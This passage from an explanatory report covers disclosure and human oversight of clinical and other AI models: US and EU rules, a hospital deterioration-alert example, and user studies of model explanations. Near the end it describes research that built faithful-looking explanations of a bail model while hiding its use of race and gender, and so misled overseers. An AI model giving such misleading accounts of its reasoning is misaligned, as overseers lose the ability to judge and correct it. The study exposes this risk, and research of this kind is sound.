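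According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, another law firm's summary, the agency gave two more specific reasons when it proposed the change. One was the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The other, which bears directly on whether disclosure helps users, was that nobody had shown the model cards to be clinically useful.

If doctors don't open the descriptions, or if reading them doesn't change their decisions, developers are paying to produce documents that protect nobody. Green's worry about false security also applies, since a hospital might feel safer just because the documents exist. But the lack of demonstrated benefit doesn't show that the descriptions are useless. Developers had been supplying the information for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, which is a short time in which to show an effect on patients.

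How researchers measure the use of these descriptions also matters. A purchasing committee might read a tool's description once and reject the tool because its developer had trained it on patients unlike the hospital's own. Records of how often doctors clicked on the description would miss this benefit, and so would a study of patients treated with the tools the hospital bought.

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association supported much of the proposal but asked ONC to leave the decision support criterion as it was. It also warned that removing the privacy and security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to healthcare providers. Removing the source attributes could have the same effect, since a hospital that still wants the information would have to negotiate for it, and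 a small hospital may have little leverage with a large vendor.

The association's letter suggests that hospitals saw some value in the source attributes, but neither the letter nor ONC's argument shows whether doctors used them. ONC had proposed removing 34 criteria and in the end removed 14, keeping all those on privacy and security, but it still dropped the source attribute requirements. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) counts this among the more substantial changes because it ends the transparency, documentation and annual review duties that HTI-1 had created.

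Developers can still publish the information if they choose. National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law. The FDA's recommendations cover much of the same information as the source attributes, but they are not binding and apply to developers who want to stay outside device regulation.

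### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives more of the checking to organisations. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or hospital. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, assessing students, scoring creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency, as well as AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law.

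The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which in the original Act included many medical devices.

Article 10 requires developers to use training, validation (tuning) and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. A developer who trains a model on hospital patients and markets it for general practice is responsible for the mismatch, even if no doctor notices it.

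Article 10 relieves the end user of a check that she is badly placed to make, since the developer holds the records and can count how many patients over 95 they contain. But it works only for settings that the developer has foreseen, so a clinic that uses the model outside its intended purpose gets no assurance from it.

Under Article 13, developers must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, the system's accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. The instructions must include other items only "when appropriate": performance for specific groups, specifications for input data, and other relevant information about the training, validation and test data. Developers must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where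 applicable". A deployer could therefore receive instructions that comply with the Act and still learn less about the training data than an American doctor could under HTI-1.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, since they include both the knowledge to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. The FDA also recognises automation bias, but responds by taking urgent uses out of its exemption.

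Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that assigned oversight to an exhausted doctor and ignored the doctor's objections would have trouble meeting this last duty, even if the developer had disclosed everything.

Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that they control those data. Suppose a bank buys a credit model intended for salaried customers and uses it on applications from the self-employed. The developer could not have prevented this, so the duty falls on the bank. To notice the problem, the bank needs to know what the model was for and preferably whom its training data covered, so it depends on the instructions required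 under Article 13.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system from the Act's own list, except one for critical infrastructure, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation must explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A rejected loan applicant might discover that the bank had used an out-of-date income figure. Because she knows her own income, she could catch an error that the loan officer had no way to see.

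The explanation she receives comes after the decision, however, and need not cover the training data. The right also does little for most patients, because it does not apply to systems classed as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. It does apply to emergency triage systems, which the Act itself lists as high-risk.

### Whom each regime relies on

| | Who checks the reasons for an output | Who checks whether the data are suitable | What happens when the user has no time |
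|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | The doctor | The doctor, from the developer's description | The software is a device, and the FDA regulates it |
| HTI-1, until HTI-5 takes effect | No one in particular, as developers did not have to give reasons for single outputs | Any user who reads the source attributes | No special provision |
| EU AI Act | The overseer whom the deployer appoints; in some cases the affected person, afterwards | The developer for training data, the deployer for input data that it controls | The deployer must still give the overseer the support she needs |

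The FDA asks the most of individual doctors. To use everything it recommends that developers disclose, a doctor would have to compare the training population with her own patients, look for weaknesses in the validation studies and consider what is missing from an individual patient's record. She is well placed to consider the patient's record, but for the other two tasks she would need figures about her hospital's patients that she may never have seen. A hospital committee could do those two tasks once for everyone.

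The EU's arrangement avoids making each doctor repeat that work, but the developer and the hospital may both fail to compare the training data with the hospital's own patients. The developer may consider its data representative of hospitals in general, while the hospital assumes that the developer has dealt with the matter. The user may then be the only person left who could notice a mismatch, and under the Act she may have been told little about the data.

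None of these rules explicitly requires evidence that people can in fact catch a system's errors, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. The FDA comes closest when it says that some developers may need to test their software on users.

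## How each check works in a hospital example

Suppose a company sells a decision aid that warns hospital staff when a ward patient is deteriorating. Every hour it reads each patient's record, estimates the patient's risk, and sends an alert if the risk is above a threshold. The company trained it on records from a city teaching hospital, and a small rural hospital has bought it. A doctor there wants to identify deteriorating patients early enough to treat them. With each alert, her screen shows the risk and the inputs that contributed most to it.

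The aid, the two hospitals and all their figures are invented, but the design is common. The company labelled a training record as positive if the patient went to intensive care within the next 24 hours. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 deterioration models that hospitals had put into use. Developers had trained nine of them at least partly on unplanned transfers to intensive care.

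### Does the label match the goal?

The doctor wants to know which patients are deteriorating, but the aid predicts which patients will be transferred to intensive care. A transfer also requires a free bed.

*Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care* (Harris, Singer and colleagues, 2018) followed 12,380 ward patients whom critical care staff had assessed in 48 British hospitals. On average, the patients were equally ill whether the critical care unit was full or not. But 38% reached critical care within a week when the unit had at least two free beds, 32% when it had one, and 25% when it had none.

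Some of the patients who stayed on the ward did not need critical care. But bed availability also affected who was transferred. Among patients the assessor had recommended for critical care, a quarter were never transferred when at least two beds were free, and half were never transferred when the unit was full. A label based only on transfer would count all of these patients as not needing critical care, and a model trained on it would learn to give lower risks to similar patients.

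Hospitals also differ in how often they admit patients to intensive care. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* (Robert, Coudroy and colleagues, 2015) compared ten French intensive care units. Units where beds were usually free admitted 80.1% of the patients referred, against 61.6% where beds were scarce. The patients differed somewhat in age, so beds may not explain the whole gap. In *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, which covers 546 Japanese hospitals, the share of patients on ventilators who went to intensive care ranged from 0 to 100%. Nearly two-thirds of these hospitals had no intensive care beds. If a hospital without such beds tested the aid against its own internal transfers, every alert would look like a false alarm.

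So the risk on the doctor's screen is the chance that the city hospital, given its own beds and admission rules, would have moved a patient like hers to intensive care. Van der Vegt and colleagues add that transfer tends to come late in a deterioration, which leaves staff less time to prevent harm. They also note that patients who deteriorate and recover on the ward count as never having deteriorated.

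Other labels have different faults. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, which describes a deterioration score, counts deaths on the ward as well as transfers to intensive care. This includes patients who died without reaching intensive care, though labels based on death can also include dying patients whom nobody meant to transfer. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* counts a transfer only if the child died or needed organ support, such as a ventilator, within 12 hours of it. This excludes precautionary transfers, but a child whom staff treated successfully on the ward is still labeled as not having deteriorated.

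One sentence in the product's documentation could show the doctor which label the company used. Feature attribution doesn't show the label, because it only lists the inputs that raised or lowered the output. Fast breathing would probably be near the top of that list whether the aid predicted deterioration, transfer or death.

### Do the inputs make clinical sense?

Attribution helps a doctor compare the model's inputs with clinical knowledge. Suppose the screen for an 84-year-old man shows three contributions to his risk: fast breathing +1.2, low oxygen +0.8, and age −0.6. The doctor expects the first two, but the third looks wrong because very old patients are unlikely to have a lower risk of deteriorating than younger ones.

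The training label could explain the odd sign for age. Harris and colleagues found that assessors were less likely to recommend critical care for patients over 80, even after allowing for how ill they were. A model trained on transfers could therefore learn that old age lowers the risk. It would forecast transfers accurately but could suppress alerts for old people who are getting worse, much as the asthma term made some pneumonia patients look safe. The attribution lets the doctor notice the odd sign, but to work out where it came from, she also has to know what the company used as its label.

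Some inputs are harder to judge because they look sensible. Suppose the largest contribution for another patient is "lactate test ordered". The test is relevant because lactate rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, but doctors mostly order it when they are already worried. The paper on eCARTv5 notes this tendency, and the model's developers stopped using a lactate result once it was 24 hours old.

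Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this problem from an ordinary data leak. In a leak, a developer lets the model use information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. The lactate order was already in the record, so using it breaks no rule, but the resulting alert may only tell the team what one member already suspects. Signals of this kind can be very strong. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published results of models that used full records.

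An attribution can show the doctor that the order matters, which is a reason to ask more questions, but it can't show how much of the aid's accuracy depends on staff suspicions. A worried nurse may also count a patient's breathing more often, so even breathing rate can partly reflect her judgement. Yang and colleagues conclude that removing orders from the inputs is not enough and that feature importance can't resolve the problem. Users need to know whether staff collected each input routinely or because they were concerned.

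If the rural hospital's laboratory closes at night, nobody orders a lactate test at 3 a.m., and the aid loses one of its best inputs when the doctor has the fewest colleagues to ask.

### Is the alert threshold right?

A risk becomes an alert only when it crosses the threshold, and the right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let M be the harm from missing a deteriorating patient and F the cost of a false alarm. For a patient with risk p, sending no alert costs p × M on average, and sending one costs (1 − p) × F. An alert is worthwhile when

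p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

The threshold should be 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

Suppose the company chose an alert threshold of 20% for the city hospital, where a response team is always a few minutes away. At the rural hospital, the nearest large intensive care unit is two hours away by ambulance, so a late warning does more harm. But a false alarm also does more harm there, because it may take the only doctor on duty away from another patient. The staff have to weigh these harms themselves. If they decide that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, they would want alerts for patients with risks between 10% and 20%, but the aid won't give them.

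Attribution does not help with this decision, because a patient with a 15% risk has the same list of contributions under either threshold. The formula also requires the risk to be accurate and to concern the right event. A well-chosen threshold for deterioration is of limited use if the displayed number is the risk of transfer at another hospital.

### Comparing populations

To check representativeness, the doctor or her hospital has to compare the training and test data with local conditions. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) lists three meanings of a representative sample: every member of the population had a known chance of selection, the sample includes enough of each relevant group, or the sample suits the question at hand. The paper warns that even a perfect sample of one population doesn't show how a model will perform in another.

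Training data and test data don't have to meet the same standard. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), guidance by engineers from rail, aerospace and car companies, says developers may deliberately over-represent difficult or critical situations in training data. But test data meant to show how a system will perform should contain each condition in the proportions expected in use.

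The company may therefore have had good reason to train its aid on the city hospital's sickest wards, where 20% of patients deteriorate. The trouble starts if it also tested the aid there. Suppose it reports a sensitivity of 85% (the share of deteriorating patients who set off an alert) and a specificity of 85% (the share of other patients who don't). At the rural hospital only 2% of patients deteriorate, which is close to the figure van der Vegt and colleagues give for US hospital admissions. For every 1,000 patients, the results would be:

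| | City wards (20% deteriorate) | Rural hospital (2% deteriorate) |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 170 | 17 |
| Missed patients | 30 | 3 |
| False alarms | 120 | 147 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 59% | 10% |

In this example of label shift, the rural staff would get 17 correct alerts and 147 false alarms, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. By the staff's weighting, 17 correct alerts are worth 153 false alarms, so using the aid would be only slightly better than having no aid.

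Both columns assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the aid moves, but they may change. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the aid would miss more patients. If a description gives sensitivity and specificity but not how often patients deteriorate, the doctor cannot predict how many of her alerts will be false.

*Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on work at a cancer registry in British Columbia, advises developers to compare a training sample with the population on age, sex, other illnesses, ethnicity, smoking and anything else known to affect the task.

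A hospital choosing between several models could also compare how often the outcome occurred in each developer's data with how often it occurs among its own patients. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proposes simple outcome-based measures of this similarity. Its results link greater similarity to better calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome. But the model with the most similar data was not always the most useful. In one group of patients, models trained elsewhere were more useful for decisions because their predicted risks were more spread out.

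### Equipment, dates and exclusions

Cappi and colleagues recommend that developers collect data with equipment as close as possible to what people will use in practice. In the invented case, monitors at the city hospital record breathing continuously, while nurses at the rural hospital count it every six hours. Between counts, the aid reuses the last value. If a patient has no lactate result, the aid fills in the middle value from the training data, so it treats her as if she had a typical city patient's lactate. Filling gaps with a middle value is fairly common, and van der Vegt and colleagues found it in three of their 12 models.

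The difference in equipment is also realistic. *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration* describes hospitals for patients recovering after acute care as often lacking advanced monitors and having poorer electronic records. A model with more inputs may also be more likely to perform poorly at a new site. In *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score*, a version that used only vital signs did better at a new site than the full version until the researchers retrained both on some local data.

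Dates are easier to compare. If the company's records end in 2019, they don't reflect any later changes in treatment, staffing or equipment. Cappi and colleagues think the user has to watch for such changes, because the developer may not know that a hospital has bought new monitors. The hospital can do this only if it knows which years and equipment the training data came from.

Last, the hospital compares its patients with those the developer left out. Nine of the 12 models in van der Vegt and colleagues' review were built on adults in ordinary wards. Developers also used 12 other kinds of exclusion, such as maternity, psychiatric or palliative patients, and no more than three models shared any one of them. So a hospital can't assume it knows which patients a new model's developer excluded.

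Suppose the company removed maternity patients from the training data, but the rural hospital puts them on the same ward as everyone else. A healthy pregnant woman's heart beats faster than usual, and the aid may take this for a sign of illness. The doctor could not discover this problem from a table of the training patients' sex and average age.

### How much a subgroup result can show

Even a description that reports results for a particular group may offer little evidence if the group is small. Suppose the company states that the aid was right for 27 of the 30 patients over age 90 in its test, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 74% to 97%, so the aid could be wrong for one in four such patients or for one in 30. If it had been right for 270 of 300, the interval would run from about 86% to 93%.

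The interval does not show which mistakes the aid makes. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a group of 30 has about a 55% chance of containing nobody who does. In such a group, an aid that never sent an alert would be right all 30 times. To judge whether the aid catches deterioration in people over 90, the doctor needs to know how many of them deteriorated, as well as how many there were.

### Why attributions reveal so little about the data

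A doctor might hope that a sensible explanation at least implies adequate data. A scoring formula with two inputs shows why it doesn't:

log-odds of transfer = −1.5 + 0.10 × (breathing rate − 18) + 0.02 × (heart rate − 85)

In the training data, the average breathing rate is 18 breaths a minute and the average heart rate is 85. For a patient with a breathing rate of 28 and a heart rate of 110, breathing contributes 0.10 × 10 = +1.0 and heart rate contributes 0.02 × 25 = +0.5. The sum is 0, which means a risk of 50%. Shapley values, a widely used attribution method, average the effect of each input over all combinations of the others. For a simple sum like this one, they give the same two contributions when measured from these averages.

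Suppose one company fitted the formula to 200 patients and another fitted it to 20,000, and both happened to get the same weights and averages. The two models would give every patient the same score and the same attributions, because the calculation doesn't use the number of training patients.

But the doctor should put more trust in the score built from more patients. With 200 patients, the true weight for breathing rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.17. With 20,000, the range would be about a tenth as wide, roughly 0.093 to 0.107. If everything else stays the same, the patient's risk could be anywhere from 33% to 67% with the smaller dataset, and from 48% to 52% with the larger one.

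The formula also doesn't show who the patients were. Two groups of 20,000 patients, one with nobody over 70 and one with thousands over 70, could produce identical formulas. A rationale in words wouldn't help either, because "high risk due to fast breathing and heart rate" describes both models. So even a completely faithful rationale can't establish on its own that the training data are representative.

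The averages are a partial exception. If the screen displays them, the doctor can compare 18 breaths a minute with what is normal on her ward, but she is then using a small piece of data description. Attribution methods can also help explain differences between populations with suitable data. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to work out why a model's average prediction changes from one population to another. This method needs data from both populations, and the explanation on the doctor's screen is about one patient.

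### Is this patient unfamiliar?

Even if the rural hospital's patients resemble the training patients overall, an individual patient, such as the 101-year-old with pneumonia, may not. Software can measure how far a patient is from the training cases. It usually puts the inputs on a common scale first, so that a difference of ten heartbeats per minute doesn't count as much as a difference of ten breaths. Suppose breathing rates typically vary by 5 and heart rates by 20. The patient with readings of 28 and 110 differs from a training patient with 26 and 100 by 2/5 = 0.4 and 10/20 = 0.5 on this scale. The distance between them is √(0.4² + 0.5²), or about 0.64. If even the nearest training patients are much further away than this, the model has learned from few or no similar patients.

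The measure covers only the inputs in the record. A farm worker with pesticide poisoning might have breathing and heart rate similar to those of many pneumonia patients. If the record has no field for pesticide exposure, he will appear familiar. Distances also become harder to define as the number of inputs grows, and *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists this as a drawback of methods based on near neighbours. With 97 inputs, a patient may differ from everyone in some trivial way, and one vital difference can be hard to detect among 96 small ones.

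### Showing the nearest examples

The aid could also show the doctor the most similar training patients and what happened to them. She may then notice a difference that the distance calculation left out, such as that her patient came from a farm and none of them did.

But there will always be a nearest patient, even if he is not similar, so the screen also has to show the distance. The examples have the same label problem as the model, because a similar patient marked "not transferred" may have been desperately ill when no bed was free.

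The number of examples shown also matters. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) studies models that make each prediction directly from a known set of training examples. Showing the user the whole set makes the explanation completely faithful, but it may be too long to read. Suppose the aid predicts transfer to intensive care because eight of the 15 past patients it uses were transferred. If the screen shows only the nearest three, and two of these stayed on the ward, the examples contradict the prediction. The developer could avoid this by showing three who were transferred, but then the doctor would see unanimous support for a prediction based on an eight-to-seven split.

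For models that don't work this way, the similar cases may have played no part in the prediction. Training data attribution is meant to solve this problem, but Su and colleagues point out that influence functions, a well-known attribution method, give only an estimate. They also note that none of these explanations is possible if the training data are private, as patients' records usually are.

### Automatic warnings

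The aid could also warn the doctor when a patient seems unlike those in its training data. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) recommends such alerts for patients with atypical symptoms, unusual demographics or rare combinations of inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) explains how these warnings work. The software computes a familiarity score for each case and gives a warning if the score falls below a threshold. Some methods base the score on the model's confidence, but a model can be highly confident about a case unlike any in its training data. Others use the distance to the nearest training cases. Others use the size of the smallest change to the case that would alter the model's answer, since unfamiliar cases tend to lie closer to the boundary between answers.

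Researchers often set the threshold so that the software accepts 95% of familiar cases, then count how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. In one standard test with small photographs, the best methods that Stoica and colleagues compared still accepted about a quarter of the unfamiliar images on average. A warning system that works for one kind of unfamiliar case can fail for another. One version of their own method wrongly accepted 6% of pictures of house numbers but 49% of photographs of places.

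These figures come from photographs, and tests on patients' data can be unrealistically easy. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), for example, simulates unfamiliar intensive care patients by multiplying one input by a fixed factor. A real unfamiliar patient is more likely to have ordinary values in an unusual combination.

Even if warnings at the rural hospital were as good as the best ones for photographs, most of them would be false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients are unfamiliar to the software. It would flag 15 of them, but also 5% of the other 980, or 49 people. Only 15 of the 64 warnings, less than a quarter, would be right. Experiments are needed to show whether doctors can make good use of such warnings.

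Some aids also express doubt by giving a range or set of answers designed to include the right one a fixed share of the time. This guarantee depends on new patients resembling the earlier ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested such sets for kidney disease. They included the right answer about as often as intended for patients from the original source, but only 21–25% of the time for patients from another. The test was deliberately harsh, with only 100 patients in the second group and 7 of the 24 inputs missing. Still, the sets failed on unfamiliar patients, for whom a doctor would most need a reliable measure of doubt.

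Even a perfect warning would flag only patients who are unlike those in the training data. The 84-year-old man may closely resemble hundreds of training patients and still get a risk estimate that is too low, because the city hospital rarely sent people his age to intensive care.

### What the hospital has to test for itself

The rural hospital could run the aid for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. With the figures above, 300 patients would produce about 49 alerts, of which only about five would be right, enough to show that most alerts are false. Measuring what share of deteriorating patients the aid catches would take much longer. The hospital would have to follow about 1,500 patients to observe 30 who deteriorated, and if the aid caught 27 of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

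The hospital also has to choose an outcome for the test. If it uses its own transfers, its shortage of beds will distort the results just as the city hospital's beds may have distorted the training. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes the related problem that hospitals often have outcomes only for patients selected by an earlier decision. If the rural hospital counted only infections confirmed by a blood test, it would have no outcome for untested patients.

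Yang and colleagues propose that reviewers judge whether a patient was deteriorating from the record at that moment, without knowing the aid's score or what happened later. They would also count separately the predictions the aid made before the first sign of suspicion, such as a lactate order. This would show whether the aid can warn staff about patients they were not already worried about, though a doctor may have been worried before ordering anything. A silent test can't show whether patients do better when staff act on the alerts.

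| The doctor's question | Disclosure that helps to answer it | What only a local test can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the aid predict what I care about? | A statement of the training label and how staff recorded it | How often patients here deteriorate without an alert, including those who never go to intensive care |
| Does it rely on sensible inputs? | Feature attribution or a readable model, with a note of why staff collected each input | Whether the aid still works before anyone here suspects a problem |
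| Is the alert threshold right? | The threshold, with the sensitivity and specificity it gives | How many false alarms and misses it causes here |
| Were the training and test patients like ours? | A data description with ages, illnesses, exclusions, the frequency of the outcome, and the number of cases in each group | How accurate the aid is for our patients |
| Does our equipment give the same readings? | The equipment used, how often staff took measurements, and how the aid fills gaps | Whether any differences change the scores enough to matter |
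| Are the data out of date? | The dates of the training and test data | How well the aid works now, which the hospital has to keep measuring |
| Is this patient unfamiliar to the model? | The distance to the training data, the nearest examples, or an automatic warning | How often such warnings are right here |

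## Experiments on spotting a model that uses the wrong grounds

The pneumonia team found the asthma rule, but nobody knows how many similar flaws they missed. To measure how often people find such flaws, researchers build a model that relies on something it should ignore, then vary what they show participants about its reasons. They either ask participants whether they would reject the model or count how often participants overrule its outputs. Some researchers also include a sound model, because otherwise a participant who rejected everything would seem to catch every flaw.

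Researchers first have to make sure that the model has picked up the flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, which a network had to sort into age groups. They pasted a hospital's initials onto the training images of one group, children before puberty. After training, they took images without the initials that the network had put in other groups, and added the initials to them. The strength of the flaw is

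spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the pre-puberty group

Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if it scored above 85%, and normal if it scored below 10% for every signal and every group. Such signals also occur by accident. For example, they cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

### Snow, sky and bamboo

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used an attribution method called LIME to show that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues count this among the demonstrations that made explanations seem effective for finding spurious signals, but later experiments were less encouraging.

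In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition software. The testers saw photographs of dogs from four breeds at a time, the model's predictions, and maps of the image regions that counted most towards those predictions. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

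One of the models relied on a spurious signal. With two of the attribution methods, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a normal model. With a third method, Integrated Gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Most testers who saw the faulty model said that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they did not firmly reject the model, and some still recommended it.

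The maps probably did show the flaw. In a separate test without participants, the researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of them correctly with no animal present. By the more lenient of two measures, the maps from all 15 attribution methods closely matched the background.

The testers were much firmer about a model whose training photographs had wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. The maps helped little, because they looked much the same whether the labels were right or wrong. The testers relied overwhelmingly on the predictions, presumably because they could see when the model named the wrong breed. But an overseer who judges a model by its predictions will miss one that gives right answers for bad reasons, which is the kind of model explanations are supposed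 to reveal.

### Knowing what to look for

The 2020 study did not separate people who suspected a spurious signal from people who didn't. Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The participants again rated whether they would recommend a model that recognised dog breeds.

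The researchers compared predictions alone with three kinds of explanation. One was a map of important image regions, and another was a list of the most influential training examples. The last was a set of concept scores, which measure how strongly the model's answer depends on a feature that someone has defined in advance, such as a striped pattern. The median ratings were:

| | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
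|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model as highly as the normal one. Explanations lowered its rating to 3, the middle of the scale, so they raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated it 2.

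However, concept scores have the advantage that developers can use them to test for likely spurious signals before release, without depending on users to notice those signals. The method can test for a signal such as a hospital tag only if someone has already thought of it and supplied examples.

Suspicion may also lead people to underrate a normal model. Among people who saw concept scores, the warning lowered the normal model's rating from 4 to 3. The same happened among people who saw only predictions, and they then rated the faulty model above the normal one. They had no way to tell the models apart, so this reversal is probably due to chance, and other small differences in the table could be too.

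### When the map itself misleads

The 2022 study also measured what the maps showed, separately from how people interpreted them. It scored the similarity of two images from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For the age model that relied on the hospital's initials, it compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the initials. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method, so the maps did point to the flaw when the image contained the initials.

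But maps from a normal model, which ignored the initials, also resembled the ideal map, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. For dog breeds, the scores were higher, at 0.73 to 0.81. So a user who rejected every model whose map highlighted the initials would also reject sound models.

A map can't highlight the initials if the image doesn't contain them. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to choose images that contain the suspected signal and to compute the map for the answer that the signal favours. An engineer can do this, but a doctor can't choose which patients come in or which maps the software gives her. On images without the initials, maps from the faulty and normal age models were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so the flaw did change the maps. But the doctor has only one of the two models, so she can't know that its maps would have looked different without the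 flaw.

The researchers also trained models to rely on a slight blur in the background. Neither maps nor concept scores reliably revealed it, even when the researchers tested for it directly. A blur has no outline for a map to highlight, and a map that highlights the whole background doesn't show which feature of it the model uses.

These results come from image networks and the explanation methods of the time, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other kinds of data. But they fit Chen and colleagues' proof that an explanation can't help people judge an answer unless they have knowledge of their own.

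### Explanations that leave out race

Relying on a spurious signal is a mistake about what predicts the outcome. Users may also reject a model because it relies on a criterion they consider unjust, even if it predicts well. Most people know to look out for race and gender, so these criteria should be easier to notice than a hospital tag.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, worked with 47 law students who had at least some knowledge of bail decisions. The students first marked which of 37 details about a defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. They all agreed that it should leave out race and gender. They most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two details the students most wanted. It was right 83% of the time about whether a released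 defendant would flee or commit another crime.

At random, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified accounts of it. They then answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Matches the model's outputs | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
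| The actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| A simplified account | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| A simplified account | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| A simplified account | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% is large. Students rejected the model when the explanation showed that it used race and gender, and they cited those criteria as reasons. They mostly accepted the same model when the explanation left those criteria out, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

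The misleading accounts were possible because of how researchers usually score such explanations. Fidelity is the share of cases in which an account gives the same output as the model. It's a weaker standard than faithfulness, which concerns what produced the output. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an account can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong input. Suppose an acceptable input x₁ and a forbidden input x₂ always have the same value:

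- The model answers "yes" if x₂ ≥ 0.
- The account claims that it answers "yes" if x₁ ≥ 0.

The two agree on every case, but the model never uses x₁.

Real inputs rarely match so perfectly. For those cases, the researchers show that the best account without forbidden inputs disagrees with the model on at most

L + 2R + A

of cases. L is how often the best unrestricted account disagrees with the model. R is how often the best model without forbidden inputs disagrees with the original, which will be small if other inputs, such as postcode, can stand in for race. A is the extra disagreement from keeping forbidden inputs out of a readable account of that substitute model. If L is 1%, R is 2% and A is 0.5%, the misleading account will still match the original at least 94.5% of the time. A developer who reported this figure would be telling the truth, and the users would still not learn about race.

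Another six students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group was very small, but the result makes sense because the students already knew to ask about race. They would have had no reason to ask about a scanner or a hospital's initials.

### Bias through a proxy

A model can discriminate by gender without using gender as an input if it uses a proxy, which is an input correlated with gender. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared a model that was biased against women with one that was biased against people who had attended women's colleges. The 350 online participants predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers added an invented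 gender or university to each.

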